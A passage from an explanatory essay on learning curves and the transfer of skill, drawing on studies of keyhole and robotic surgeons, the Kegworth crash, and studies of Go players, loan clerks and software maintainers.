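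That conclusion is stronger than the evidence supports. Fundoplication is harder than gallbladder removal and involves a lot of stitching inside the body, whereas gallbladder surgeons mostly use clips. A surgeon with no keyhole experience might have needed 60 operations to become proficient instead of 30. To measure the transfer, researchers would have needed a comparison group of such surgeons, like Payne's student pilots who trained only in the aircraft. The evidence does show that transfer was incomplete, because experienced keyhole surgeons still needed 30 operations to become proficient.

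Gibbs and Auerbach report that surgeons who could remove a gallbladder by keyhole surgery still needed specific training before they were qualified to remove part of the bowel that way. Deziel thought that most surgeons could do gallbladder, appendix and groin hernia operations after proper keyhole training, but that fundoplication and removal of the spleen were "not for the occasional laparoscopic surgeon". In 1995 he still thought that keyhole surgery for bowel cancer belonged in clinical trials.

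### Supervised first cases

If the risk is highest in a surgeon's first few dozen operations, supervision by an experienced surgeon should reduce it. In a Japanese study described by Gibbs and Auerbach, researchers tested this by assigning eight surgeons to do ten supervised gallbladder removals during their training, while another eight had only two observed sessions. Over the next 21 months, 0.5% of the first group's patients had a major complication (bleeding, a bile leak or an injured bile duct), compared with 2% of the second group's.

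The difference was especially clear in each surgeon's first ten operations, when a supervisor would matter most. But there were only 16 surgeons, so one or two unusually careless or careful ones could have shifted the result. The surgeons also reported their own complications by questionnaire. Gibbs and Auerbach also cite a survey of urologists who had taken a two-day course in keyhole surgery. Those who then operated without further training were three times more likely to have had at least one complication than those who sought more training. However, the urologists chose whether to train further, so those who did may have been more cautious.

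In the United States, each hospital decided whether a surgeon could do the new operation. Tang explains that the committees responsible often included surgeons who wanted to do it themselves. Hospitals also had a reason to hurry, because the first in an area to offer the operation attracted most of the patients. In May 1990 a society of surgeons who used keyhole instruments warned that short courses without supervised practice did not prepare surgeons adequately. But it suggested only that supervision of a surgeon's first operations "may be desirable", and hospitals were free to ignore the advice.

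Bernard and Hartman (1993), in *Complications after laparoscopic cholecystectomy*, report that seven unusual and severe complications of keyhole gallbladder surgery alarmed New York State's health department, which then counted every incident that hospitals had reported. The rate of serious injury seemed to be about 15 times that of the open operation. By March 1992 the state had received 128 reports in about a year and a half, including six deaths. One patient, a 66-year-old woman, bled to death after a surgeon who had learned the technique at a one-day seminar punctured her aorta, the body's main artery.

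On 12 June 1992 the department issued guidelines telling hospitals to let surgeons do the operation alone only after they had assisted at five and then done ten under supervision. Hulka and Levy, in *Teaching and credentialing*, believe this was the first time an American state had set training requirements for surgeons. Surgeons had to complete these fifteen operations only once, whereas they have to meet the Leapfrog Group's minimum numbers every year. Open operations did not count towards the fifteen, however many a surgeon had done.

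A rough estimate from Moore and Bennett's figures suggests that ten supervised operations were too few. If the log-odds of an injury fall in a straight line, as in the basic learning curve, a drop in risk from 1.7% to 0.17% over 49 operations means that each operation lowers the odds by about 4.6%. A surgeon who had done ten would start operating alone with a risk of about 1.1%, six times the risk at the fiftieth operation. After thirty, the risk would be about 0.4%. But supervisors were scarce, since hardly anyone had much experience of the operation.

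Nobody seems to have measured how much the New York rule helped. Gibbs and Auerbach wrote nine years later that the effect of such guidelines on hospitals' decisions was unknown, and that the guidelines rested more on common sense and clinical experience than on rigorous evidence.

### Injuries that practice does not prevent

Supervision and practice should eventually remove the injuries caused by inexperience, but some surgeons who had done the operation hundreds of times still cut the wrong duct. In the survey by Archer and colleagues, 40% of the older group's injuries happened in a surgeon's first 50 operations, compared with 22% of the younger group's. About 30% of injuries in the older group and 33% in the younger happened after the surgeon had done more than 200 operations. Archer and colleagues concluded that at least a third of injuries had nothing to do with inexperience and might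 reflect a basic flaw in how American surgeons did the operation.

Those percentages are shares of all injuries, so the rate of injury could still have been much lower after the 200th operation. If a surgeon does 1,000 operations and causes two injuries in the first 200 and one in the other 800, a third of the injuries come after the 200th operation, but the first 200 patients face eight times the risk of the rest. The survey by Archer and colleagues supports their claim that experienced surgeons still injure patients, but it does not show that experience stops helping after 200 operations.

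Way, Stewart and colleagues (2003), in *Causes and Prevention of Laparoscopic Bile Duct Injuries*, analysed the cases of 252 patients referred to them after an injury, using X-rays, surgeons' notes and 22 videotapes. They traced the error mainly to a visual illusion in 97% of cases and to poor technical skill in only 3%. In the most common type of injury, 61% of the total, the surgeon deliberately cut the common bile duct, believing it was the cystic duct. Tissue had stuck the gallbladder to the common duct and hidden the cystic duct. As the surgeon cleared the common duct, it began to move with the gallbladder, as the cystic duct should, so it looked increasingly like the right duct to cut.

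In three quarters of the operations, the illusion lasted to the end and the surgeon finished without suspecting anything. In 33 operations, the surgeon switched to the open method because the view was difficult, but found the injury in only six of these. Surgeons also took routine X-rays of the ducts during some of the operations. The injury was visible on 43 of the X-rays, and surgeons read nine of those 43 correctly.

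Way and colleagues note that this type of injury was uncommon before keyhole surgery, and they think the loss of touch is the most important reason for the change. In open operations, surgeons could feel the hidden gallbladder and ducts with their fingers. If Way and colleagues are right, long experience of open surgery may have been a poor guide, because it gave surgeons a firm idea of how the ducts should look, but they had always been able to check it by touch. No one has tested whether this experience made them more prone to the illusion than newcomers.

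The 97% figure partly follows from how Way and colleagues defined misperception. They counted any injury in which the surgeon deliberately cut a duct after mistaking it for another, so the category would include both beginners who had not yet learned to read the screen and experts who were fooled once in a career. Misperception explains how the injuries happen, but practice may still make them rarer. Way and colleagues say that surgeons injured more patients in their first dozen operations when the technique was new, and that this mattered much less by 2003 because trainees were learning it under supervision.

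*Validation of the new “Brandenburg Acute Bile Duct (BABD) injury classification” system* (2026) cites an analysis of 307,788 operations in which the rate of bile duct injury fell from 0.69% in 1994–1999 to 0.22% in 2010–2014. This fall of about two thirds is roughly what one would expect if inexperience had caused two thirds of the injuries and training had removed them, though better cameras and safer ways of identifying the ducts must have contributed.

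Current figures for bile duct injury depend on which injuries researchers count and whether the operation is planned or an emergency. *The difficult laparoscopic cholecystectomy* (2025), a review, puts major injuries at 0.1% of planned operations and 0.3% of emergency ones, and injuries of all kinds at 0.4% and 0.8%. *Major iatrogenic bile duct injury during elective cholecystectomy* (2023) cites a Swedish rate of 0.3%. It also cites an American rate for injuries needing surgery, which levelled off at 0.23% even as surgeons gained experience. Way and colleagues had suspected that surgeons were close to the limit of human performance at this task. Many American surgeons have since started using robots for the operation, and *Patient Complexity and Bile Duct Injury After Robotic-Assisted vs Laparoscopic Cholecystectomy* (2025) reports injuries in 0.72% of robotic operations, compared with 0.23%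 of keyhole ones.

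## Surgeons and pilots moving to a new machine

Most European surgeons who now operate mainly with robots switched from open or keyhole surgery without any formal robotic training, according to *The transferability of laparoscopic and open surgical skills to robotic surgery*. They sit at a console away from the patient, watch a three-dimensional picture, and use hand controls and pedals to steer the instruments on the robot's arms. Like the surgeons who took up keyhole gallbladder removal, they already knew the anatomy and had to learn the equipment. A change of machine is a good case for studying negative transfer, because the aim stays the same while the controls change.

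### How an old habit gets in the way

With practice, people come to respond to a familiar cue with little thought. This helps on a new machine where the same cue needs the same response, and causes trouble on one where it needs a different response.

Keyhole instruments pivot where they pass through the wall of the abdomen, so the tip moves in the opposite direction to the surgeon's hand. On a robot the tip follows the hand, and Urade, Yamasaki and colleagues (2024), in *Assessment of first-touch skills in robotic surgical training*, think keyhole surgeons have to adjust to this difference. For example, a keyhole surgeon who is new to the robot and wants to reach tissue on the left is used to moving the hand to the right. The surgeon has to notice that this is wrong, stop the movement and start the opposite one, which a newcomer with no keyhole practice does not have to do. The correction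 takes a little time, and if it fails, the instrument goes the wrong way.

This kind of interference should appear only at the steps where the old and new responses differ, and it should fade as the new response becomes a habit. It may not make the surgeon worse overall, because the surgeon still has useful skills, such as judging where to put a stitch. Transfer is negative only if the interference outweighs the benefit of those skills.

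### From one surgical robot to another

The da Vinci, an American surgical robot, has dominated the market since 2000, and several rivals have appeared in the last 15 years. In *Assessing effectiveness and skill transferability in multi-platform simulated training*, Liu, Burr and colleagues (2025) looked for research on how well people's skills carry over between robots early in their training. Of 609 studies, only five qualified. All five were observational, with between 10 and 71 participants each, none of whom operated on a living patient. Liu and colleagues rated the risk of bias as moderate in three studies and serious in two.

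In the most informative of the five studies, by Ghazi and colleagues (2023), fifteen urologists sewed the bladder to the urethra in a model, as surgeons do after removing the prostate. They used the ordinary da Vinci robot, whose instruments enter the body through several cuts, and within two weeks repeated the task on a version whose instruments all enter through one. Assessors scored them on two scales, one for general skill with a robot and one for this kind of sewing, with higher scores better on both.

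| Five surgeons in each group | General skill, old robot | General skill, new robot | Sewing, old robot | Sewing, new robot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novices (under 10 operations on the old robot) | 17.3 | 18.1 | 15.9 | 16.3 |
| Experts on the old robot only (over 250 operations) | 27.0 | 24.1 | 26.9 | 21.8 |
| Experts on both (over 250 on the old, over 50 on the new) | 27.0 | 25.0 | 25.7 | 23.7 |

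The surgeons who were expert only on the old robot lost 2.9 points on one scale and 5.1 on the other, both statistically significant falls. They also found the new robot harder work. Liu and colleagues define transfer as keeping or improving performance after the change. By this definition, these surgeons transferred only part of their skill and the novices, whose scores hardly changed, transferred all of theirs, although the novices had little skill to lose.

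On the new robot, the experts on the old one scored 6.0 points more than the novices for general skill and 5.5 more for sewing. Negative transfer would have put them below the novices. Experts on both robots scored 6.9 points more than the novices for general skill and 7.4 more for sewing, so the experts on the old robot had about 87% of that advantage in general skill and 74% in sewing. Transfer was incomplete, but closer to full than to none. Some of the advantage may come from years of surgery in general, and each group had five surgeons, so one unusual surgeon could shift any of these averages.

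Old habits may not explain much of the fall either. Surgeons who had already done more than 50 operations on the new robot also scored 2.0 points lower on it than on the old one, on both scales. Liu and colleagues call these scores stable because the fall was not statistically significant, but it is about two thirds of the fall in general skill among surgeons new to the robot. The task was probably harder through a single cut. If so, being new to the machine explains about 1 point of the fall in general skill and 3 points in sewing, and that includes the effects of old habits and lack of practice. Everyone used the old robot first, so repeating the task may also have raised the later scores and hidden part of the loss.

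Differences between machines can be very large. In another of the five studies, 27 students used four different robots to move pins from one hand to the other and on to a target. All finished within three minutes on one model of da Vinci, but none did on a British robot called the Versius. The students had no habits to unlearn, but if experienced da Vinci surgeons had done equally badly on the Versius, people could easily have blamed their experience.

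In the other studies, experience on one robot seems to help on the next. Ten surgeons with more than a year on the da Vinci took a median of 38.5 seconds to complete an exercise on a simulator for a rival robot, the Hugo, compared with 60 seconds for people with no surgical experience. A study of ten trainees who practised on simulators for both robots found no significant difference in how long they took to reach the required standard, but it was too small to detect anything but a large difference.

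The last study is harder to interpret. Seventeen surgeons took a four-day course on the Versius. Those who had done 30 or more robotic operations gained 4.3 points in general skill, those with 5 to 29 gained 1.5, and those with fewer than 5 gained 2.7. Liu and colleagues take the most experienced group's large gain as a sign that their skills had carried over. The gain could also be large because old habits got in the way on the first day and then faded. But the most experienced group did best on most of the simulator tasks, which makes Liu and colleagues' explanation more likely.

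### From keyhole instruments to the robot

A robot differs more from keyhole instruments than from another robot, so interference should be easier to find when keyhole surgeons move to a robot. Urade and colleagues tested 11 urologists who already operated with robots, 13 keyhole surgeons who had never used one, and 15 medical students. All of them used the hinotori, a Japanese robot similar to the da Vinci. After a tutorial and 15 minutes of practice, they did four exercises on the hinotori's simulator, scored as percentages, and then closed a wound in a model with the real robot.

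| Task (median results) | Robotic surgeons | Keyhole surgeons | Students |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pegboard | 95.0% | 92.0% | 91.5% |
| Camera and clutch | 93.1% | 49.7% | 89.1% |
| Energy pedals | 90.9% | 85.2% | 95.0% |
| Sewing a sponge | 90.6% | 43.1% | 46.2% |
| Time to close the wound | 368 seconds | 666 seconds | 1,095 seconds |
| Quality of the wound closure | 12 points | 10 points | 7 points |

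The energy pedals switch on the electric current that the instruments use to seal tissue. Students did significantly better with them than keyhole surgeons, and spent the least time applying current wrongly. This comes closer to negative transfer than anything in the robot-to-robot studies, because people with surgical experience did worse than people with none. The cause could be a habit from the pedals used in keyhole surgery, but the simulator recorded only the errors, not their causes.

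Age is another serious explanation, and the one Urade and colleagues prefer. The students' median age was 24, the keyhole surgeons' 36 and the robotic surgeons' 47. The robotic surgeons also scored below the students on the pedals, even though they had practised with similar ones, but the difference was not significant. Age explains this better than a habit from keyhole surgery does, though the robotic surgeons had typically done about 100 keyhole operations too. The students' only significant advantage over either group of surgeons was over the keyhole surgeons on the pedals. Comparing three groups on six measures takes 18 comparisons, so one such result could easily be due to chance.

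The clutch lets the surgeon reposition the hand controls without moving the instruments. The gap on this exercise looks much larger, at 49.7% against 89.1%, but was not statistically significant. Urade and colleagues describe the underlying differences as minimal, and the simulator's formula for turning them into a score is confidential.

Keyhole surgeons closed the wound with the real robot in about 40% less time than students did. They seem to have carried over a complex skill but may have had trouble with a simple one. This would fit with interference affecting particular steps, since sewing on a robot still depends on knowing how to place a needle and tie a knot.

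*Crossover-effects in technical skills between laparoscopy and robot-assisted surgery* looked for interference when people switch between the two techniques. Sixty people at three levels of experience did a sewing task six times with keyhole instruments and six times with a da Vinci robot. When they switched from keyhole instruments to the robot, experts' time rose from 44 to 84 seconds and intermediates' from 68 to 100. Experts who switched from the robot to keyhole instruments handled the tissue with 46% more force.

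Those figures compare the last attempt on one machine with the first on the other. They would look much the same if sewing with the robot were slower for anyone on a first try, or if keyhole instruments always took more force. The experts took 84 seconds on the robot, which was still faster than the intermediates. To show interference, researchers would have to compare the experts' first attempts on the robot with those of equally skilled people who had not just been using keyhole instruments.

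Studies of novices give a cleaner test, because researchers can decide what novices practise. *Transfer of open and laparoscopic skills to robotic surgery*, a systematic review, covers 24 simulation studies of the move from keyhole to robotic surgery. In one, novices who trained on a keyhole simulator cut their time on a basic robotic task from 167 to 120 seconds, but those who trained on a robotic simulator did better still. In another, novices who practised on keyhole simulators improved at all four robotic tasks, while a group with no training did not improve significantly. These comparisons resemble Payne's with student pilots and suggest positive but incomplete transfer. They are weaker evidence about surgeons who have done hundreds of keyhole operations, whose habits are much stronger than a novice's after a short course.

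Results for experienced surgeons conflict. In one of the 24 studies, surgeons trained in keyhole surgery did significantly better than people without that training at placing rings, sewing and guiding a needle with a robot. *Robotic-assisted versus laparoscopic bowel anastomoses*, a randomised experiment, found that surgeons with keyhole experience scored about the same as novices when they used a robot to join pieces of bowel. It concludes that their skill did not carry over, which would mean that it neither helped nor harmed them.

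The same paper cites a more worrying result from an earlier change, the move from open to keyhole removal of the prostate. The risk that the cancer would return within five years was 12.3 percentage points higher for patients whose surgeon had previously done the open operation. The paper treats this as a lack of transfer. If the comparison was with surgeons who had never done the open operation, it would strictly be negative transfer, and on an outcome that matters far more than a simulator score. But the surgeons were not randomly assigned their backgrounds, so the difference may be due to how they learned the keyhole method. Surgeons who start with that method have often learned it under supervision, while those who come from open surgery may have taught themselves, as many gallbladder surgeons did.

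The evidence on moving straight from open surgery to robotic surgery also conflicts. *The transferability of laparoscopic and open surgical skills to robotic surgery* cites one comparison that concluded robotic surgery needs different skills from both open and keyhole surgery, and several others that found open surgical skill did carry over.

### After the first few dozen operations

Most of these experiments measure people's first hours on a robot. Surgeons' records cover a longer period, and *Learning Curve for Robotic Colorectal Surgery* (Wong, Teo and Ngu, 2024) reviews 23 papers on them. Learning curves of 13 to 20 operations mostly come from surgeons who already had advanced keyhole skills, and Wong and colleagues conclude that keyhole experience shortens the curve. However, one study they cite found that surgeons could go straight from open to robotic rectal surgery with a learning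 phase of 17 operations, which is within the same range. Estimates for rectal surgery range from 12 to 74 operations, and surgeons' backgrounds are only part of the reason. At one hospital, the first surgeon to use the robot needed 74 operations to get through the initial phase, and those who followed needed 25 to 30.

If interference fades with practice, surgeons with different backgrounds should end up with similar results. *Robot-Assisted Radical Prostatectomy Beyond the Learning Curve* (Zambudio-Munuera, Millán-Ramos and colleagues, 2026) compared two surgeons at a Spanish hospital who removed prostates with the same model of da Vinci robot. One had done keyhole prostate surgery before, and the other had trained directly on the robot. The comparison covers 93 patients and leaves out each surgeon's first 40 robotic operations.

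Their patients did about equally well. Rates of continence and erectile function were similar six months after surgery, as were rates of cancer recurrence over a median of 11 months. The share of patients who met all five of the hospital's criteria for a good result was 23.6% for the surgeon without keyhole experience and 21.1% for the other. The surgeon without keyhole experience was faster, at a median of 70 minutes against 120.

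The 50-minute difference is not good evidence that keyhole habits slow surgeons in the long run, because with only two surgeons it could come from temperament, teaching or any other difference between them. The slower surgeon's patients also had slightly larger prostates. The similar results for patients fit the idea that early differences fade, but they do not confirm it, because the first 40 operations, where interference would have been strongest, are missing.

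### The Kegworth crash

On the evening of 8 January 1989, part of a fan blade broke off in the left engine of a British Midland Boeing 737-400 climbing out of London for Belfast. The aircraft shuddered and the pilots smelled burning. They throttled back the right engine, which was working normally, and then shut it down. The left engine kept running until it lost power on the final approach to East Midlands Airport, and the aircraft hit the embankment of the M1 motorway near Kegworth. Of the 126 people on board, 47 died.

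Both pilots of the Boeing 737-400 that crashed near Kegworth had flown earlier versions of the 737. According to the official investigation, *Report on the accident to Boeing 737-400 G-OBME near Kegworth, Leicestershire* (Trimble, 1990), the captain had flown 13,176 hours, including 763 on 737s, but only 23 of those were on the 400 series. The first officer had flown 3,290 hours, including 192 on 737s, of which 53 were on the 400. Their preparation for the 400 was a one-day course on how it differed from the 300 series, including a new engine display with short illuminated markers in place of long mechanical pointers. Their airline, British Midland, had no simulator with this display, so a pilot would probably first see it indicate a failing engine during a real flight.

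Old experience could have misled the captain in two ways, one of which involved the gauges that show how much each engine is vibrating. The left engine's gauge reached its maximum within two seconds and stayed there for about three minutes, but neither pilot remembered seeing this. The captain said that he rarely looked at these gauges because he thought them unreliable. They were unreliable on earlier jets because they also picked up vibration from other sources, such as rough runways. Airlines had removed them from several types, including the DC-9, which the captain had flown and which Trimble thought was the probable source of his distrust. The gauges on the 737-400 were much better, but the captain's training had not pointed this out.

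This fits the mechanism closely, since ignoring the gauge made sense on one machine but was wrong on another that looked similar. But the first officer missed the reading too, and he had never flown a jet before the 737, so he had no bad experience of old gauges to unlearn. He also named the wrong engine, beginning to say "left" and then saying "right" when the captain asked which one was causing the trouble.

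Trimble suggests other reasons why both pilots missed the reading. The new marker was much less conspicuous than a mechanical pointer and sat close to a brighter number in the same colour. In a survey of 120 British pilots who had used the display, 64% of those at British Midland and 39% of those at other airlines thought it did not draw attention effectively to rapid changes. The survey took place after the crash, which may have influenced the answers. Fewer than 10% of the pilots reported any difficulty changing from the older instruments.

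The captain's knowledge of air conditioning may also have contributed to the error. He said afterwards that he had suspected the right engine because the smoke seemed to come from the passenger cabin, which he believed got most of its air from that engine. Trimble found that this reasoning might have worked fairly well for other aircraft the captain had flown, but on the 737-400 some of the cabin's air came from the left engine.

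Trimble did not treat negative transfer as the main cause. The captain gave the order to throttle back 19 seconds after the shuddering began, and only later learned from a member of the cabin crew that there had been smoke in the cabin. Trimble thought it unlikely that thoughts about air conditioning had much influence in so short a time, and more likely that the captain had simply accepted the first officer's judgement.

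A third habit came from training rather than from older aircraft. Nearly every engine problem in the simulator had ended with the pilots shutting down an engine, and Trimble was not surprised that they did the same under pressure. Yet in the same training they had learned to avoid hasty action and to identify a problem before responding to it. They had a drill for vibration and another for smoke, but none for both together.

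The shuddering stopped just as the pilots throttled back the right engine, which made their mistake very hard to notice. It probably stopped because they had switched off the automatic throttle a moment earlier, which let the damaged engine settle. Trimble thought that only "an exceptional crew" would have questioned whether throttling back had caused the improvement, and that the accident would probably not have happened without this coincidence. Several passengers and three of the cabin crew saw flames or sparks from the left engine, but none of them told the pilots.

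Trimble lists five contributing factors: the unfamiliar combination of symptoms, the pilots' haste, their failure to take in the engine display, the end of the shuddering and the lack of any report of flames. Knowledge of older aircraft is not among them. Nobody can say whether a crew without such knowledge would have chosen the right engine, and the pilots' long experience probably helped them with everything else that evening, from flying the aircraft by hand to carrying out the shutdown procedure accurately. After the crash, British Midland gave its pilots more practice at handling broken fan blades, but its simulators could not produce heavy vibration and fumes at the same time.

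## Bank clerks, software maintainers and game players

With games, researchers can decide what beginners practise and compare the results, whereas nobody could choose what the Kegworth captain had flown before the 737-400 or repeat the flight with a captain who had flown something else. Schilling, Vidal and colleagues (2003) ran such a comparison in *Learning by Doing Something Else* to test an assumption behind much research on learning curves, that people improve fastest at a task by doing only that task.

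### Learning Go by playing something else

In a laboratory experiment, researchers had teams of students play computer games and measured how quickly they improved at Go, a board game in which two players take turns placing black and white stones on a grid to surround territory. The rules are simple but the game is hard to master, so beginners can keep improving for a long time. Some teams specialised in one game. Others divided their time between Go and Reversi, a related game in which players also compete for territory by placing black and white stones on a grid. A third set of teams played two unrelated games.

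Staats, Gino and Pisano (2009), who reused the design in *Varied Experience, Team Familiarity, and Learning*, describe how it works. Teams with two games played four rounds of one and then four of the other, because learners get confused when tasks alternate too quickly. Teams often try out new strategies, which makes their scores jump about, so the researchers averaged the scores over each hour. They then fitted a learning curve in which both sides are logarithms:

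log(score) = a + b × log(games played so far)

Here b is positive if practice helps, because higher scores are better. Every doubling of the number of games multiplies the score by 2 to the power b, so players learn much less from the hundredth game than from the tenth.

Teams that mixed related games learned significantly faster than teams that specialised or mixed unrelated games. The other two groups did not differ significantly from each other. Schilling and colleagues think the likely cause is "implicit learning or insight", meaning that players pick up a principle common to both games, with or without being able to state it. Students who compared two stories before trying the ray puzzle may have done something similar.

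The result for unrelated games counts against the rival explanation that variety helps by relieving boredom. If that were the reason, switching to any other game should have helped. But the lack of a significant difference is weaker evidence than a measured difference of zero, since a small experiment can easily miss a modest effect.

A fast rate of learning also doesn't guarantee a high score. Suppose the curve counts only games of Go, and one team plays 40 of them while another plays 20 and spends the rest of its time on Reversi. If b is 0.10 (an invented value) for the team that plays only Go, the other team needs a b of about 0.12 to reach the same score. Before taking people off their main task to practise a related one, an employer would need to know whether the faster learning makes up for the lost practice.

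The players were beginners who worked in teams, at their own pace, on something they enjoyed. Staats and colleagues suggest keeping the teams together mattered. They cite a study of pizza stores that found no significant relation between varied experience and learning. Staff turnover there was around 300% a year, so employees rarely worked together for long.

### A Japanese home-loan line

Bank clerks who process loan applications have much more practice and much less freedom than the students. Staats and Gino (2012), in *Specialization and Variety in Repetitive Tasks*, studied the home-loan line at Shinsei Bank in Japan from June 2007 to December 2009. The bank had divided the work into 17 stages, such as checking a scanned form against the original, typing in part of an application, requesting a credit report and approving or rejecting a loan by fixed criteria. Excluding managers and people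 who stayed only briefly, the records covered 598,393 tasks by 111 clerks, with an average of 2.74 minutes per task.

Each morning the bank's software assigned each clerk to a stage, usually the one where they had last worked, and moved them if work piled up elsewhere. One manager described the aim this way: "When the machines orchestrate the work, the people can just be plugged in." Because the software assigned the work, the study avoids much of the selection problem that affects studies of surgeons. Staats and Gino also tested whether some clerks consistently got more varied work than others, and found no sign of it.

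Their model gives separate slopes to four kinds of experience, according to whether the clerk gained it at the same stage or at other stages, and on the same day or on earlier days:

log(minutes) = clerk + stage + date + b × (same stage, today) + c × (other stages, today) + terms for earlier days

Each task a clerk had already done at the same stage that day was associated with a fall of about 0.034% in the time the next one took, and each task at another stage with a fall of about 0.012%. The substitution rate is therefore about 2.8, similar to the rates for heart and pancreatic surgeons. Staats and Gino convert the larger effect to 5.6 seconds per task, but 0.034% of 2.74 minutes is about 0.06 seconds, so their figure is about a hundred times too large.

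Staats and Gino calculated that a clerk who stayed at one stage would do the 100th task of the day about 3.7% faster than average, while a clerk who split the day evenly among four stages would do it about 2.3% faster. The difference is a little over two seconds on a typical task.

Switching accounts for part of the time lost to variety. The coefficients in the bank study imply that the first time a clerk changed stages, the next task took about 14% longer, or some 23 seconds. After a thousand changes, the delay was about 6%. Kc and Staats had suggested that surgeons who switch often learn to manage their routines as a set, and the shrinking delay is some evidence that people get better at switching.

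### When variety overtakes specialising

Staats and Gino report the opposite result over longer periods. They estimate that after 10,000 tasks, about a hundred days' work, a clerk who had divided the tasks among four stages would work 23% faster than one who had done them all at a single stage.

Most of that figure comes from how the model describes long practice. The model lets the benefit of experience peak and then reverse, on the theory that skill keeps rising while boredom reduces effort. It also lets experience at other stages increase the value of experience at this one. The table uses the coefficients from one version of the model to calculate the time per task for clerks with different amounts of practice, compared with a clerk on the first day. It leaves out the effects of switching and of practice earlier the same day.

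| Tasks done on earlier days | All at one stage | Spread evenly over four stages |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 3.5% less | 1.6% less |
| 2,500 | 6.9% less | 3.9% less |
| 5,000 | 8.0% less | 7.5% less |
| 7,500 | 3.7% less | 10.6% less |
| 10,000 | 7.0% more | 13.5% less |

The specialised clerk is faster up to about 5,000 tasks. Beyond that, the specialist slows down so much that after 10,000 tasks at one stage they are slower than on their first day. This is hard to believe of someone typing the same fields every day, and few clerks had done nearly that many tasks at one stage. The average clerk in the records had done 2,326 tasks at the relevant stage, with a standard deviation of 2,362, so 10,000 is more than three standard deviations above the average. Staats and Gino describe 10,000 as about one standard deviation above the average, which is true only when tasks at all stages are counted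 together.

On average, clerks had done 5,295 tasks on earlier days, roughly the point at which the two strategies are equal. The records therefore give good evidence that variety does little harm over several months and some evidence that it helps after that, but the 23% is mostly an extrapolation. Another check also points to a smaller benefit. When Staats and Gino added a measure of how evenly each clerk's past work was spread over the stages, a more even spread was associated with slower work, although the disadvantage shrank as clerks gained practice at the stage they were working on.

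They had expected specialising to work better than variety within a day, although Schilling and colleagues had found that related variety helped within a single experiment. They point out that the students in that experiment were new to the games and had time to think about them. A clerk who does over a hundred short tasks a day has little time to notice what they have in common.

Unlike the experiment with the unrelated game, the bank's records cannot distinguish the effect of such insights from that of relief from boredom. Staats and Gino treat all 17 stages as related because they all belong to the same loan and involve entering data into a computer. Their results therefore do not cover unrelated experience, such as a clerk's time in the bank's call centre.

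Harvard revoked Gino's tenure in 2025 after accusations of data fabrication involving at least four of her studies; she denies them (Chavez, 2026, *Federal Judge Dismisses Former HBS Professor Francesca Gino’s Claims, Averting Trial*). The bank's computer system generated the home-loan records, and Staats, her only co-author on the paper, told the Many Co-Authors project that Gino was not involved in collecting them. The project counts receiving data from a third party as collecting them, but it doesn't check co-authors' answers and did not ask who did the analysis.

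### Software maintainers

Resolving a software fault takes much longer than typing in a form. In *A Matter of Balance*, Narayanan, Balasubramanian and Swaminathan (2009) analysed 5,711 maintenance tasks by 88 people at an offshore company that supported other firms' software. According to Staats and Gino, these tasks took two and a half days on average. They explain that Narayanan and colleagues treated tasks on the same software module as alike, so someone who kept working on one module was specialising.

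Narayanan and colleagues found that specialising raised productivity. Variety helped up to a point, but too much slowed learning, and the most productive people balanced the two. They measured the balance with an adaptation of the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, which Kc and Staats later used to score the variety in surgeons' caseloads.

The maintainers did about 65 tasks each, and the clerks about 5,400. Boredom after thousands of repetitions could explain why the bank's specialists slowed down, but it is less likely to explain why variety helped maintainers who had done only about 65 tasks. A more plausible explanation is that knowledge carries over from one module to another, for example when a fault in one part of a program resembles a fault the person has already traced in another. This would also explain why variety helps only up to a point, because a person who sees each module only once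 or twice never learns any of them well.

Staats and Gino cite research on software developers by Boh, Slaughter and Espinosa (2007) to support the view that specialised practice helps more than varied practice when people have little experience. The bank figures fit this view, since the specialised clerk is ahead for the first 5,000 tasks.

Narayanan and colleagues also found that when people left a group, the loss of their varied experience affected the group's productivity more than the loss of their specialised experience. A manager who looks only at how fast each person works would miss this, because someone who knows a little about many modules may be slower at any one of them and still be hard to replace. Individuals and organisations may also differ partly because a company can keep specialists in several related areas, which gives it variety without requiring any one person to switch.

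### Does faster work mean safer work?

The students' scores, the maintainers' productivity and the clerks' times all measure how well or how quickly people did ordinary work, whereas the surgical studies mostly counted deaths and injuries. An improvement on one kind of measure does not necessarily mean an improvement on the other.

A clerk's mistakes seldom mattered at the bank because two clerks typed in the same data and the computer compared their entries. If they differed, it passed the work to two more clerks. The computer rejected about 3% of entries. Staats and Gino tested only speed because quality was high and hardly varied. In their model, tasks that ended in a rejected entry took about a third longer than others, so mistakes at the bank did not come mainly from rushing. Unclear or complicated forms were probably both slow to enter and easy to get wrong.

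Speed also depends on how hard people try. The clerks earned an hourly wage with no bonus for speed, but on Saturdays they could go home once the work was done, and they took about 15% less time per task than on Mondays. That is several times the gain from specialising for a whole day. Staats and Gino found no loss of quality on Saturdays, which suggests that clerks had time to spare during the week. In work with less checking, people could make the same gain by leaving out a safety step, and a record of times would not show the difference.

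Rare failures are also much harder to study than speed. Suppose researchers want an 80% chance of detecting that practice cuts the average time for a task by a quarter. If times vary as much as the bank's, a standard sample-size formula gives about 420 tasks in each of two groups. For the same chance of detecting a one-quarter cut in a failure rate, from 1 in 1,000 to 0.75 in 1,000, they would need about 220,000 tasks in each group. The home-loan line processed enough tasks for that, but few workplaces do, and the Massachusetts heart records fall far short.

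A manager has the same difficulty. A new rota might make a clerk 10% faster but raise the chance of a serious, undetected error from 1 to 2 in 100,000 tasks. If the clerk does 100 tasks a day, the rota saves about 27 minutes daily, which the manager can see in the first week. The extra error comes about once in 1,000 working days, or every four years. By then the manager would have judged the rota a success, and one error would not be enough evidence to change that judgement.

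People can differ greatly in speed and still get similar results, as the two Spanish prostate surgeons did. Even so, varied practice should arguably reduce serious failures even more than it improves speed. Most tasks are routine, so average speed mainly reflects how well people handle the usual case. Failures often happen in unusual cases, and someone who has worked on several related tasks has met more kinds of problem. A clerk who has done both form-checking and data entry might recognise a badly scanned page that a specialist would type in as it stands. If the insight that Schilling and colleagues proposed is real, it should help most in situations where nobody has a routine.

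But variety also gives people more routines to confuse, as Kc and Staats argued about surgeons, and people are most likely to pick the wrong one in an unusual case. The clerks' delay after changing stages suggests that the last task was still interfering with the next. The delay lasted a few seconds, and the bank's computer would have caught most wrong entries, but a surgeon who cuts the wrong duct often gets no such warning.

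None of the studies of games, software or loans can settle which effect is larger. The closest thing to a test is the Massachusetts heart records, in which variety within the beating-heart operation went with better results and variety outside it with worse ones. Typing in a loan application and typing in a credit report could be seen as versions of one job or as two jobs. The surgeons' results would predict that variety helps in the first case and hurts in the second.

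## AI developers moving from chatbots to agents

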